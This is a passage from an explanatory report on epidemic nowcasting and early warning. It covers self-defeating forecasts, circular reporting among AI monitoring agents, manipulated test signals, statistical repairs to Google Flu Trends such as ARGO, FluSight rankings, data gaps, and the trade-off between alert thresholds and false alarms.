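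Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, where ε now limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change. The model is trained to minimise an error function, where γ is how sharply the function curves around its lowest point and β is how quickly its slope can change. The proof shows only that retraining converges to a stable model, which can still be wrong about illness. If guidance also sends healthy people to the doctor, as news of the 2009 outbreak in Queens seems to have done, the clinic figures rise too and retraining preserves part of the error.

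### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Guidance can also make a correct warning look false. In an extreme example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event never happens if its forecast probability is above one half and always happens if it is below. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. A health department in this position would act on a warning and prevent the outbreak, retrain its model to expect no outbreak, and get no warning of the next one.

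A milder version takes longer to notice. Suppose outbreaks followed 8 of the last 10 sharp rises in a signal. The department then acts on every warning and prevents three-quarters of the outbreaks, so only 2 follow the next 10 rises. A model retrained on all 20 cases estimates the risk at 50%. After another 20 cases, it estimates the risk at 35%. If the department warns the public only when the estimated risk is above 40%, the warnings stop, although the risk without action is still 80%.

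*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that medical predictions are often made in order to prevent the predicted condition. Outcomes alone are therefore a poor basis for retraining a model. Yang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, propose AI agents that adjust their alerts using experts' verdicts and later outcomes. Without a record of the response to each alert, such an agent would treat every outbreak its alerts prevented as a false alarm.

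One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) illustrates this with a simplified Covid-19 forecast. If officials act whenever the forecast is above one half, and action always works, no single probability can be correct. Two conditional forecasts can both be correct, with a 100% chance of an outbreak without action and 0% with it. In the health department's case, the forecasts would be 80% without action and 20% with it. Estimating them requires some past cases in which nobody acted. Officials also tend to act in the most threatening cases, so a simple comparison of cases with and without action would make their actions look less effective than they were.

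Accuracy may not be the right goal. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate prediction is always possible by a statistical standard that judges forecasts as a group, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, suppose an outbreak would infect 10% of a town without any warning, and each percentage point in the forecast makes people careful enough to prevent one point of infection. A forecast of 5% would be accurate but leave 5% of the town infected, while a forecast of 10% would be wrong by 10 points but prevent the outbreak.

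### Evidence from simulated and real epidemics

In *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, Record and Pershing (2020) simulated an epidemic in which people reduced their contacts in response to information. When people reacted to current infections, the peak was about 8% lower than with no reaction. When they reacted to a forecast of the peak, it was about 12% lower, and they had more time to adapt. Forecasts that were too high lowered the peak further, while forecasts that were too low raised it. If people adapted very slowly, the forecast hardly mattered. Record and Pershing chose the curve that linked forecasts to contacts, so the simulation can't show whether real people respond this way. They ask whether a forecaster should exaggerate to prompt a stronger response, and note that trust in a series of forecasts builds over time.

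Forecasts of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa were far too high. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* cites a forecast of 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, based on data up to the end of August 2014. The final count for the epidemic was 28,610, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*.

The warnings themselves may have caused part of the gap. In *Ebola in West Africa*, Frieden and Damon (2015) describe how CDC's worst-case projections helped prompt a massive international response. In CDC's model, the epidemic would decline once more than 70% of patients were in effective isolation and burials were safe. That finding led to community isolation facilities and contracts for burial teams. For Liberia, CDC had projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases by 21 January 2015 if countries acted urgently.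 Frieden and Damon put the actual number at 8,500 to 24,000.

This match suggests the response worked, but it comes from the agency that built the model, and the high forecasts have other possible explanations. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, found that some widely used modelling practices can produce large errors and too much confidence in the results. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* considers uneven exposure to the virus. If a minority of people had most of the risky contacts, the epidemic could have slowed once many of them had caught the disease, while most of the population was still susceptible. Case counts alone do not show how much each factor contributed.

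A forecast's influence on policy is clearer in Britain in March 2020. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) traces the effects of a report by Imperial College London, which projected that demand for critical care would far exceed the number of beds. The government's scientific advisers had been offering a range of measures, but two days after discussing the report on 16 March they made a single firm recommendation, to close schools. The government changed its strategy as soon as the report appeared and adopted almost all the recommended measures within days. Van Basshuysen and colleagues consider the effects on advice and policy well documented, but call a direct effect on individual behaviour "more speculative".

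They also explain why the Imperial projections were not self-defeating. Each projection described what would happen under a particular policy, so a different outcome under a different policy does not refute it. Critics still called the model too pessimistic, which may have made the government more reluctant to order the short lockdown its advisers were calling for in autumn 2020. If so, people made the same error that retraining would have introduced into a model, treating an averted disaster as evidence that the warning was exaggerated.

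Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, measured how much a policy change can reduce a forecast's accuracy. They used language models to estimate how people in France would change their contacts during Covid-19, and fed the results into 13 weekly forecasts of hospital admissions for the autumn of 2020. The largest errors came in the forecasts that began on 12 and 26 October, just before the second national lockdown. When restrictions tightened after a forecast began, the forecast overestimated contacts by an average of 11% one week ahead and 50% four weeks ahead, compared with the model's estimates when given the actual policies. The researchers made these forecasts years after the lockdown, so the study could not measure how a forecast influences policy.

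Few epidemic models that include behaviour have had their forecasts tested. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review of Covid-19 models in which behaviour responded to the epidemic. Of the studies reviewed, 68% fitted their models to observed data, but only 25% compared forecasts with what happened.

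### Circular reporting

A system can also receive its own output back through other systems. Suppose a local website reports a cluster of pneumonia cases. One monitoring system issues an alert, another treats the alert as news and issues its own, and the first then counts the second alert as confirmation. Yang, Shan and colleagues call the problem circular reporting and describe it as a critical risk for AI agents.

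Counting repeated reports as independent can greatly inflate the estimated probability of an outbreak. Suppose the initial probability is 5%, and a report is three times as likely if the outbreak is real as if it is not. One report raises the probability to about 14%, and three independent reports raise it to about 59%. If two of the three merely repeat the first, the correct figure is still about 14%, but a system that counts them separately will calculate about 59%.

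Yang, Shan and colleagues propose that agents alert experts only when several indicators agree. This is a sensible protection against noise, but it works only if the indicators are independent. They therefore recommend tracking the source of every item and separating original signals from AI-generated content. Google guards against one version of the problem by excluding its own AI products' searches from Google Trends. The proposal by Yang, Shan and colleagues is conceptual and illustrated with a hypothetical outbreak, so it does not measure how often circular reporting occurs.

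People can create the same loop without any AI. *Using Social Media To Predict the Future* (Phillips, Dowling and colleagues, 2017) compares social media users to a network of sensors. Ordinary sensors do not usually influence one another, so comparing their readings can expose a false one. But social media users read each other's posts, and after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, users trying to identify the bombers settled on an innocent man as they passed information around. A system that counted their posts would have found many sources in agreement.

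### Signals worth faking

The 2014 critique of GFT used the term "red team dynamics" for attempts by the people being observed to manipulate the data for their own ends. It found no sign of this in GFT. Faking flu searches would have achieved little, because GFT's output was only a chart.

If software automatically sends extra vaccine to any region whose estimate crosses a fixed threshold, people who want the vaccine to go to a particular region have an incentive to raise its estimate with extra searches. Local estimates are among the most useful things search data can offer, but they are also the easiest to distort, because a small place already close to the threshold needs few extra searches to cross it. Raising the share of searches about flu from 0.4% to 0.5% takes about 10,000 extra searches in a region with 10 million searches a week, but only about 100 in a town with 100,000.

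A dispute over Covid-19 tests in New York State in October 2020 shows how hard it can be to tell whether people have distorted a signal. On 6 October, Governor Andrew Cuomo placed Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village of 26,000 people, under restrictions that closed schools and non-essential businesses and limited worship to 10 people. The state assessed such areas mainly by the share of tests that were positive. According to The Forward's *A Hasidic village's coronavirus tests went from 34% positive to 4%*, the village's share fell from 34.2% to 4.2% in about a month.

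Cuomo and village leaders credited the restrictions with the fall. Irina Gelman, the county health commissioner, suspected it was partly due to patients with symptoms refusing tests, which doctors had told her was happening. She also said the village was doing fewer tests while hospitalisations had increased, though her office did not provide figures. Joel Petlin, who headed the village's public school, replied that people everywhere were reluctant to take the tests, and worried that her statements might stoke antisemitism. Gelman said the cause needed further investigation.

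Some of the reported refusals were attempts to avoid the health department rather than to change the statistics. The New York Times' *A New York county's miraculous improvement prompts suspicions* (2020) quotes a doctor's message that some patients did not want the department "bothering them". But a recorded call obtained by The Forward urged residents of Borough Park, in Brooklyn, to avoid tests because these raised the neighbourhood's figures. In The Forward's *In Brooklyn virus 'red zone'*, an anonymous resident said that prominent community members used the opposite tactic, urging healthy people to get tested as often as once a week. The city health department said it was not concerned that community posters were artificially reducing testing, since the area's share of positive tests was still high.

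Both tactics can lower the share of positive tests without preventing any infections. Suppose 100 infected and 200 uninfected people take tests, so that 33% are positive. If 92 of the infected people skip the test, the share falls to 3.8%. Reaching the same figure by testing more uninfected people would take 2,300 more tests. Laboratory tests are often the reference data for checking a population proxy, so distorted test results could also make an accurate search-based estimate look wrong.

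### What a human pause can change

In the flu example, a reviewer who blocks half of the guidance reduces g from 0.5 to 0.25, and the estimate settles at 5.3% instead of 8%. If the reviewer instead approves every message after a week's delay, the estimate still rises to 8%, but more slowly. The delay helps if new clinic figures arrive in the meantime and the reviewer uses them. Reviewing messages does not affect searches prompted by a public chart that updates automatically.

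Having a person approve warnings does not fix the training data. If an approved warning prevents an outbreak, the model's records still contain a warning with no outbreak after it, unless someone also records the response. Circular reporting may mislead a reviewer who sees three alerts on a screen as much as it misleads the software. Calling a hospital near the supposed outbreak would help, because the hospital's answer does not depend on the alerts.

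Manipulation can continue even when humans make the final decision, because people still respond to the signal's consequences. In New York, people decided when to impose and lift the restrictions, and senior officials said they looked at more than the share of positive tests. The doctors' messages gave them other evidence, and Gelman had raised her doubts publicly. Cuomo eased the restrictions in late October, citing a fall in the positive share to 2% as "dramatic progress", according to The Forward's *Cuomo eases COVID-19 restrictions in upstate Hasidic hub*.

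## How far better statistics repair the estimates

Google could have used CDC's weekly figures to correct GFT's estimates during the two years they ran high. Both series are public, so researchers have worked out how much that would have helped.

### The case that the failure was avoidable

The 2014 critique of GFT tested two alternatives. One projected the current ILI percentage from older CDC figures and the time of year, without search data. The other also used GFT's estimate and its recent errors. The mean absolute error below is the average size of the misses, in percentage points of doctor visits.

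| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| GFT alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures and time of year | 0.311 |
| Both combined, with GFT's recent errors | 0.232 |

Estimates from the older CDC figures alone had an error 36% smaller than GFT's, and estimates that combined those figures with GFT had an error 52% smaller than GFT's. Even CDC figures three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu than GFT did.

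A still simpler method uses CDC's latest figure as the current estimate. Martin and colleagues tested this rule on the 147 weeks from October 2010 to July 2013, using the preliminary figures that CDC released at the time. The rule's squared errors added up to 17.0, against 177.4 for GFT, or typical errors of about 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points. In the 29 weeks when ILI was above CDC's baseline, the rule came within 10% of the final figure 12 times and GFT only twice.

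Martin and colleagues then improved on the rule by keeping GFT's weekly change and discarding its level:

estimate = last week's CDC figure × (1 + c × relative change in GFT since last week)

The model's single parameter, c, had a fitted value of 0.65. Suppose CDC's last figure was 4% and GFT has since risen from 8% to 10%, an increase of 25%. The estimate then rises by 0.65 × 25%, or about 16%, from 4% to 4.65%. GFT's level was twice as high as it should have been, but this does not affect the relative change if the ratio stays constant.

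The correction reduced the sum of squared errors to 12.1. In the winter of 2012–13, the corrected estimates peaked at 5.9%, one week rather than three after CDC's peak of 6.1%.

Martin and colleagues estimated c at 0.66 using only data from before that winter. Google could therefore have applied the correction before its worst season. Instead, it released a retrained model more than nine months after the January peak.

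The researchers chose the form of their equation after seeing how GFT had failed, so the result benefits from some hindsight. The value of c also varied by region, from 0.35 in New England to 1.0 in the region that includes Iowa and Kansas, and the best national value for Google's retrained model in 2013–14 was 1.1. But the correction was useful even when c was inexact, since the old value of 0.65 still made the retrained model's estimates more accurate that season.

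### What the one-number rule leaves out

The one-number rule can never show a rise before CDC does. Its error is the change since the last report, which is small in most weeks and largest when an epidemic takes off. Google built GFT to detect those takeoffs, so a low average error is not enough for the rule to replace GFT.

Yang, Santillana and Kou measured this by correlating the weekly changes in each estimate with those in CDC's figures. From March 2009 to July 2015, the correlation was 0.71 for GFT and 0.44 for the one-number rule. In 2012–13, GFT's worst season, it was 0.50 for GFT and 0.13 for the rule. Even then, searches contained information about the direction of the epidemic that last week's CDC figure did not. Google's mistake was to use searches without also using CDC's latest figures.

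One reasonable argument for keeping the search estimate separate from CDC's figures is that an estimate that starts from those figures will share their errors, so its agreement with them is less reassuring. Google could have met this objection by publishing both a search-only estimate and one corrected with CDC's figures.

### How ARGO combines searches with past figures

Yang, Santillana and Kou proposed a fuller repair called ARGO, short for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data". In outline, it works as follows:

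1. Collect the last two years of ILI percentages and of search volumes for 100 queries.
2. Write the current ILI percentage as a weighted sum of earlier ILI percentages, going back about a year, and of current searches for each query.
3. Choose the weights that make the squared errors over those two years as small as possible, plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights.
4. Estimate the current week. When CDC's next figure arrives, move the two-year window forward by a week and start again.

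The penalty is needed because the model has about 150 possible weights and only 104 weeks of data. Without it, many different sets of weights would match the past perfectly. The penalty also removes weak queries. Suppose two unrelated queries, measured on the same scale, would have weights of 1.0 and 0.3 without a penalty. A penalty that lowers each weight by 0.4, but never past zero, leaves the first at 0.6 and the second at zero. On average, ARGO kept 14 of the 100 queries each week.

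GFT added all its queries into one total, so a query that stopped tracking flu continued to count as much as before. ARGO can reduce that query's weight within weeks. The two-year window is a compromise, because a shorter window would adapt faster to drift but contain fewer flu seasons, making overfitting more likely.

Yang and colleagues compared ARGO with GFT and two simpler methods. The table below shows each method's root mean square error divided by that of the one-number rule, which repeats last week's figure, for the same period. A value above 1 means that the method did worse than the rule.

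| Period | GFT | Last three CDC figures | Those figures plus GFT | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 to July 2015 | 2.22 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 2009 pandemic | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

ARGO beat the one-number rule in every period, and its typical error overall was about a quarter of GFT's. GFT's figure for the pandemic overstates its accuracy, because Google had fitted the updated model to part of that outbreak. GFT's best non-pandemic season was 2014–15, when Google had begun to add CDC's figures to the model as the season went on.

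Simply adding GFT to recent CDC figures did not reliably improve the estimates. It greatly reduced the error in 2010–11 but increased it in the next two seasons, probably because the weights still reflected a time when GFT had been more accurate. The 2014 critique had found a clear gain from its own combination, which also used GFT's recent errors, since tracking errors can reveal when an input has become unreliable.

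ARGO's estimates were also less accurate when flu departed from its usual pattern. In the week ending 2 May 2009, as the pandemic began, the model's reliance on past seasons made its estimate too low. The following week, it gave more weight to searches, which corrected the error. In 2012–13, when searches surged, ARGO's estimated peak was one week late, while GFT's was about four weeks late.

All of these results are retrospective. Yang and colleagues used only queries chosen from earlier data, and when they repeated the test with CDC's unrevised figures, ARGO's accuracy hardly changed. Google Trends figures vary from one download to the next, so they also downloaded data for the same queries on 25 days in April 2015, and ARGO still did better on average than the other methods. But they designed ARGO knowing how GFT had failed, and they acknowledged that a sudden change to the search engine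 would still affect ARGO's accuracy until the model adjusted.

### Deciding when to refit a model

Refitting ARGO every week is practical because the model is small. Refitting a large AI model can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so its operator has to decide when the expense is worthwhile. Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, treat this as an investment decision with three options:

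- Retain the model as it is. This costs nothing now but assumes that nothing relevant has changed.
- Recalibrate it, by collecting a small sample of true outcomes and estimating a correction.
- Refit it on new data, which is expensive but removes the effect of past drift.

They are concerned with researchers who use a model's predictions in a further analysis, such as estimating how an outcome depends on age or income. Each option gets a score based on the error in that analysis:

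score = −(expected error) − (λ/2) × risk − (θ/2) × ambiguity

Risk is variation from ordinary sampling, and ambiguity is variation from not knowing how far the model has drifted, and so how well a correction will work. The values of λ and θ express how much the operator dislikes risk and ambiguity, respectively. Because the budget is fixed, refitting leaves less money for collecting data, so it can have the higher expected error.

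Suppose recalibrating and refitting carry the same risk, but recalibrating has an expected error of 0.50 and an ambiguity of 0.20, while refitting has an expected error of 0.60 and no ambiguity. An operator who doesn't mind ambiguity (θ = 0) should recalibrate. At θ = 2, ambiguity adds a penalty of 0.20, so recalibrating scores 0.10 worse than refitting and the operator should refit. Hoffman and colleagues suggest choosing λ and θ so that the method seldom recommends any change just after training, when there should be little drift to correct.

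They applied the method to electricity prices and to GFT, and concluded from the flu example that retaining a model is "rarely reasonable in practice". GFT was an especially easy case for recalibration because CDC published the true outcomes every week for free. Google still kept the 2009 model for four years. The decision is much harder when a system's operator has to pay for each true outcome, for instance by testing a random sample of people for infection.

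### Google's flu forecasts of 2025–26

*Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) announced on 30 September that a Google model had come first in CDC's evaluation of the previous season's forecasts. The forecasts were made for FluSight, a challenge CDC has run nearly every year since 2013–14. The task differs from GFT's in two ways. Teams predict laboratory-confirmed hospital admissions instead of doctor visits for flu-like symptoms, and they predict them for the coming weeks.

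CDC ranks the forecasts mainly by the weighted interval score. Each forecast gives a central value and a set of ranges, and the score penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the outcome, so lower is better. CDC's benchmark is the one-number rule, which here carries forward the previous week's admissions. According to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), only 12 of the 39 models consistently beat this benchmark in every jurisdiction. CDC's ensemble of the submitted forecasts was one of the 12 and ranked seventh overall. *Title evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021-22 and 2022-23 seasons* (2024) reports that only six of 23 models beat the benchmark across all weeks and places in 2021–22, but 12 of 18 did the following season.

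Google produced its forecasts with Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), an AI system that writes scientific software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The user supplies a problem and a way to score solutions. A language model writes a program, and ERA runs and scores it. A search procedure then chooses which program to revise next, dividing its effort between the best programs so far and less explored ones. The language model can also draw on published papers or combine two existing methods.

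In a test on Covid-19 admissions in 2024–25, ERA selected a program for each forecasting period by its score on the preceding six weeks. Its forecasts averaged a weighted interval score of 26, compared with 29 for CDC's Covid-19 ensemble. Choosing among thousands of programs on six weeks of data risks overfitting, as choosing 45 queries from 50 million did. Aygün and colleagues guarded against this by scoring each selected program on later weeks, but only after the season had ended. The flu forecasts are stronger evidence because Google submitted them every week before anyone knew the outcome.

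CDC's evaluation is also a more independent check on Google's result than the public leaderboards that Google Research (2026) cited in April 2026. Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who ran those leaderboards, was also a consultant on the project.

Google's published accounts suggest that the winning model learned from reported hospital admissions, not from searches. Aygün and colleagues trained their Covid-19 programs on past hospital data, and two of ERA's copies of other teams' methods did worse than the originals, which had used additional outside data. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, list Google Trends among the inputs to ERA's retail sales forecasts but mention no search data for flu. This evidence is indirect, but if the inference is correct, Google made search-based flu estimates famous and now leads the field with a model that doesn't use searches.

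A model can rank first with only a modest lead. In the Covid-19 test, ERA's score was about 10% better than the ensemble's, a useful but not transformative improvement. Ranks can also change quickly. Influpaint, the model described in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026), ranked 24th of 27 in 2023–24 and first of 36 the following season by unadjusted weighted interval score. By its score relative to the benchmark, it came only 11th in that second season, and its 90% ranges contained the true figure just 53% of the time. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no single type of model was consistently best, though ensembles did better overall.

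Turning points remain difficult to forecast. CDC reports that its ensemble's forecast ranges missed both the rise in admissions in late December 2025 and the fall in mid-January 2026. A model that uses only past admissions can detect a sudden turn only after it has begun. Search data could help most at these points, as it did when ARGO's estimates were corrected in May 2009.

Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot* describes CoSMo, a later Google model that estimates US flu rates from search data alone. It uses a language model to turn search terms into a compact numerical summary, so researchers don't have to choose a list of queries. Google's researchers report that it matched or outperformed more complex ensembles. But they still have to fit such a model to official flu rates, and a change in how people search could still make its estimates less accurate.

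### When the reference data stop

All these methods depend on recent reports from clinics or hospitals. Martin and colleagues' correction shows what happens without them. Suppose ILI starts at 2%, GFT rises by 20% a week, and the operator uses c = 0.65 when the correct value has become 1.1, as it did in 2013–14.

1. After one week, the estimate is 2.26% and the true figure is 2.44%, so the estimate is 7% too low.
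2. If CDC publishes the true figure, the next estimate starts from it, and the error stays at about 7%.
3. If CDC publishes nothing, each estimate has to start from the previous estimate. After six weeks, the estimate is 4.2% and the true figure is 6.6%, so the estimate is 37% too low.

The operator cannot discover that c has changed, because that too would require CDC's figures.

The US federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, just as the flu season was beginning. Laboratories continued to test for flu, and CDC's archive now contains results for every week of the shutdown. The share of specimens that tested positive rose from 0.5% in the week ending 4 October to 1.9% in the week ending 8 November. A forecaster who carried the first figure forward would have underestimated the share in the week ending 8 November by a factor of nearly four.

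The harm from such a gap depends on its timing. Five weeks without data from mid-November would have been much worse, because the positive share rose from 3.3% to 25.5% by the week ending 20 December. A short gap in a slow season may do little harm, since three-week-old CDC figures still gave better estimates than GFT.

The archive also illustrates why models are hard to test afterwards. It contains the finished counts but not the dates on which CDC published them, so a researcher who tests a model on those weeks could give it figures that nobody had at the time. The model would then appear to have stayed accurate during the shutdown.

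Partial reporting can be harder to notice than a complete stop. Suppose hospitals admit 1,000 flu patients in each of two weeks, but the share of admissions they report falls from 80% to 60%. The reported count drops from 800 to 600, and a model that recalibrates to it will show a 25% decline in illness. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of April 30, 2025* (2025) warned that lower reporting rates could affect the validity of the agency's forecasts. CDC tracks the share of hospitals that send complete data, so a system could check that share before treating a fall in admissions as real.

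An operator can prepare for interruptions by withholding data from a model to see how well it fills the gaps. Lemaitre and Lessler did this with Influpaint, which treats a flu season as an image, with weeks along one side and places along the other, and fills in the missing parts. When they hid several weeks in the middle of Maryland's season, the model produced a plausible curve with a wider range of uncertainty. It did the same for whole states, such as Illinois and North Carolina, producing plausible curves from other states' data. But it failed for the start of Florida's 2023–24 season, when admissions were far higher than in neighbouring states. A model can fill a gap with what usually happens, which is of little help in an unusual outbreak. In a national shutdown, data from neighbouring states would be missing as well.

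Search-based estimates are especially valuable when official reports stop, because searches continue to arrive, but the estimates cannot then be checked against those reports. If a news story doubled flu searches during the gap, ARGO would have no new ILI figures for reducing the weight of the affected queries, and its estimates would rise with the searches, much as GFT's did. Many countries are always in this position because they have no regular flu reports.

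## From estimate to action: thresholds and false alarms

Suppose a health department knows that a district has a 20% chance of an outbreak this week. That is a good reason to phone the local hospital, but probably not to close the schools, because a needless closure does far more harm than a needless phone call.

### The probability at which acting pays

The probability of an outbreak is p. If the department acts and there is no outbreak, the net loss is C, which includes losses such as missed school days. If it doesn't act and there is an outbreak, the net loss is L, the harm that acting would have prevented minus the losses that acting would have caused.

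1. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C.
2. Not acting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × L.
3. Acting is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C/(C + L)

In an invented example, C is 1 and L is 99 for the phone call, so the threshold is 1%. For closing the schools, C is 40 and L is 60, so the threshold is 40%. If the estimated probability of an outbreak is 20%, the department should call the hospital and leave the schools open. A program that warns only when an outbreak is more likely than not has a threshold of 50%, which is appropriate only if a missed outbreak is no worse than a false alarm.

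The rule requires a probability, but a nowcast like GFT's gives a level. Suppose a hospital needs extra beds if ILI is above 5%, and the nowcast is 4.5%. If the nowcast's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the chance that ILI is really above 5% is about 16%. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the chance is about 31%. A hospital with a threshold of 25% should therefore open the beds in the second case but not the first. The hospital can't apply the rule if the operator publishes the level without its uncertainty.

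C and L also differ from place to place. *Automated Cluster Detection of Health Care–Associated Infection* recommends setting a warning threshold according to the sensitivity users need and what it costs them to respond. However, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2017) report in *How to select a proper early warning threshold* that disease control centres throughout China were using thresholds recommended by the national centre, despite recognised limitations.

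### Why most alarms about rare outbreaks are false

A hypothetical system watches 1,000 districts, one of which has an outbreak in any given week. It raises an alarm for 90% of real outbreaks (its sensitivity) and a false alarm in 5% of the districts without one, so its specificity is 95%.

- The one real outbreak produces 0.9 alarms a week on average.
- The other 999 districts produce 999 × 0.05, or about 50.
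- The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that turn out to be real, is 0.9/50.9, or 1.8%.

Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if L is at least 55 times C. The operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. Adding a second, equally accurate check with independent errors, and requiring both checks to agree, would raise the positive predictive value to 24% but catch only 81% of outbreaks.

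*Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems* describes the automated alert system that China has run since 2008. When reported cases cross a threshold, the system texts county staff, who then investigate. For hand, foot and mouth disease, *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China* reports that the system had a sensitivity of 92.7% and a specificity of 95.0%. *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms* reports that the system gave many false signals in its first years and did worst for diseases with many cases but few outbreaks.

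Lu, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatic Warning Practice of Multi-Source Surveillance and Multi-Point Trigger for Infectious Diseases* that only 0.57% of the signals from an earlier system in Zhejiang province were real from 2014 to 2016. They evaluated a newer system in Yuhang, a district of 1.36 million people in the same province. It combines hospital records, school absences and disease reports. In the first four months of 2024, it produced 4,598 signals, or 38 a day, and staff judged 36% of them to be real. It caught 71 of the 91 outbreaks that the district recorded in that period.

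That figure depends on which signals count as real. Lu and colleagues included any signal that turned out to be an early sign of an outbreak, which gave 1,675. Only 71, or 1.5% of all signals, needed a response on site. Some of the others might have become outbreaks if local health centres had not intervened, so the number of useful signals probably lies between 71 and 1,675.

Yuhang's false alarms had another cause besides low base rates. One category, "angina syndrome", mostly picked up non-contagious throat complaints and accounted for 88% of the false alarms. Dropping it would have raised the share of signals that were real from 36% to about 80%, but it would also have lost 280 real signals.

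### Screening for a new pneumonia in Shanghai

A system for detecting the rarest events can be worth running even if every alarm so far has been false. Liu (2026), in *数智疾控 翻开“十五五”新篇章*, a report for China Youth Daily, describes software that uses clinical records rather than behavioural proxies to screen pneumonia cases in more than 400 Shanghai medical institutions for signs of an unknown disease. More than 20 criteria can contribute to a flag, including clusters within a household or workplace and travel to an area with an outbreak. For example, the software can link several family members who develop pneumonia of unknown cause at about the same time, even if they went to different hospitals.

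Between October 2025 and September 2026, the software screened more than 220,000 cases of infectious pneumonia and flagged about 1,700, or roughly five a day. Investigators ruled out pneumonia of unknown cause in all of them. They had initial laboratory results within 24 hours and finished their initial inquiries in an average of three days.

No missed outbreak has come to light, but there may have been none to find, so we can't tell from this record how likely the software is to catch a new disease. We can estimate an upper limit on its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. When none of n independent alarms is real, that share is probably below 3/n, here 0.18%. Even at that limit, investigating every flag is worthwhile only if missing a real event is at least about 570 times as bad as a needless inquiry. The ratio is surely far higher for a virus that could cause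 another pandemic, but the same flags would be a very poor basis for closing a hospital or warning the public.

### What higher sensitivity cost in Weifang

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison Between Threshold Method and Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Early Warning*, compared three ways of issuing warnings in the Chinese city of Weifang. All three used flu-like illness figures, searches on Baidu, doctors' diagnoses, medicine sales and emergency calls. The first method used automatically adjusted thresholds. The second was a supervised machine-learning model, trained on days that experts had labelled as needing a warning or not. The third was an unsupervised model that looked for unusual days without using labels.

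The test covered 182 days from December 2022 to May 2023 and used the experts' labels as the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of false warnings, but it follows from their other figures. The results for both the threshold method and the supervised model are consistent with 17 days that needed a warning and 165 that did not.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Warnings | Correct | False | First warning |
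|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thresholds | 71% | 85% | 37 | 12 | 25 | 11 December |
| Supervised model | 82% | 87% | 35 | 14 | 21 | 16 December |
| Unsupervised model | 100% | 80% | 63 | 17 | 33 or 46 | 11 December |

The unsupervised model's figures are inconsistent. If 17 of its 63 warnings were correct, 46 were false, but a specificity of 80% implies 33 false warnings. The overall accuracy of 82% in the paper's supplement also points to 33.

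The unsupervised model caught five more days than the thresholds did, but gave 8 to 21 more false warnings. By the action rule, that is worthwhile if missing a day is more than about two to four times as harmful as a false warning. The supervised model missed fewer days and gave fewer false warnings than the thresholds, but its first warning came five days later. At the start of an epidemic, that delay could matter more than either improvement.

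Yang, Shan and colleagues inaccurately cite this result as evidence that machine learning gave warnings about five days earlier than "static" thresholds. The thresholds in the original study were adaptive, and they gave their first warning on the same day as the unsupervised model.

About a third of the warnings in Weifang were correct, although all three methods had lower specificity than the imaginary system with 1,000 districts. This is because the base rate was higher in Weifang, where experts thought a warning necessary on 9% of days. Only 0.1% of the imaginary districts had an outbreak in a given week. With the unsupervised model's published sensitivity and specificity, those 1,000 districts would produce about 200 false alarms a week.

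### The NHS app and the "pingdemic"

Unlike the systems in China, which sent their warnings to health workers, the NHS Covid-19 app in England and Wales advised the public directly, without anyone approving each message. Launched in September 2020, the app used Bluetooth to estimate how close two phones had been and for how long. If a user reported a positive test and agreed to share it, the app calculated a risk score for each contact from distance, duration and the infected person's likely infectiousness. Contacts whose score exceeded a set threshold received an alert, or "ping", advising them to isolate for up to 10 days.

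The NHS Covid-19 app measured individual exposure rather than a population proxy, but it is an unusually well-documented case of automated guidance. In the week to 21 July 2021, it sent a record 689,313 alerts, according to the BBC's *NHS Covid-19 app pings rise by over 70,000 to new record*. Davey and Holton (2021) reported for Reuters that Stellantis had cut a shift at its van factory in Luton and that the pub company Greene King had temporarily closed 33 pubs for lack of staff. Just under 10% of retail workers were absent, and around 30% at some companies. The government allowed some key workers to take daily tests instead of isolating.

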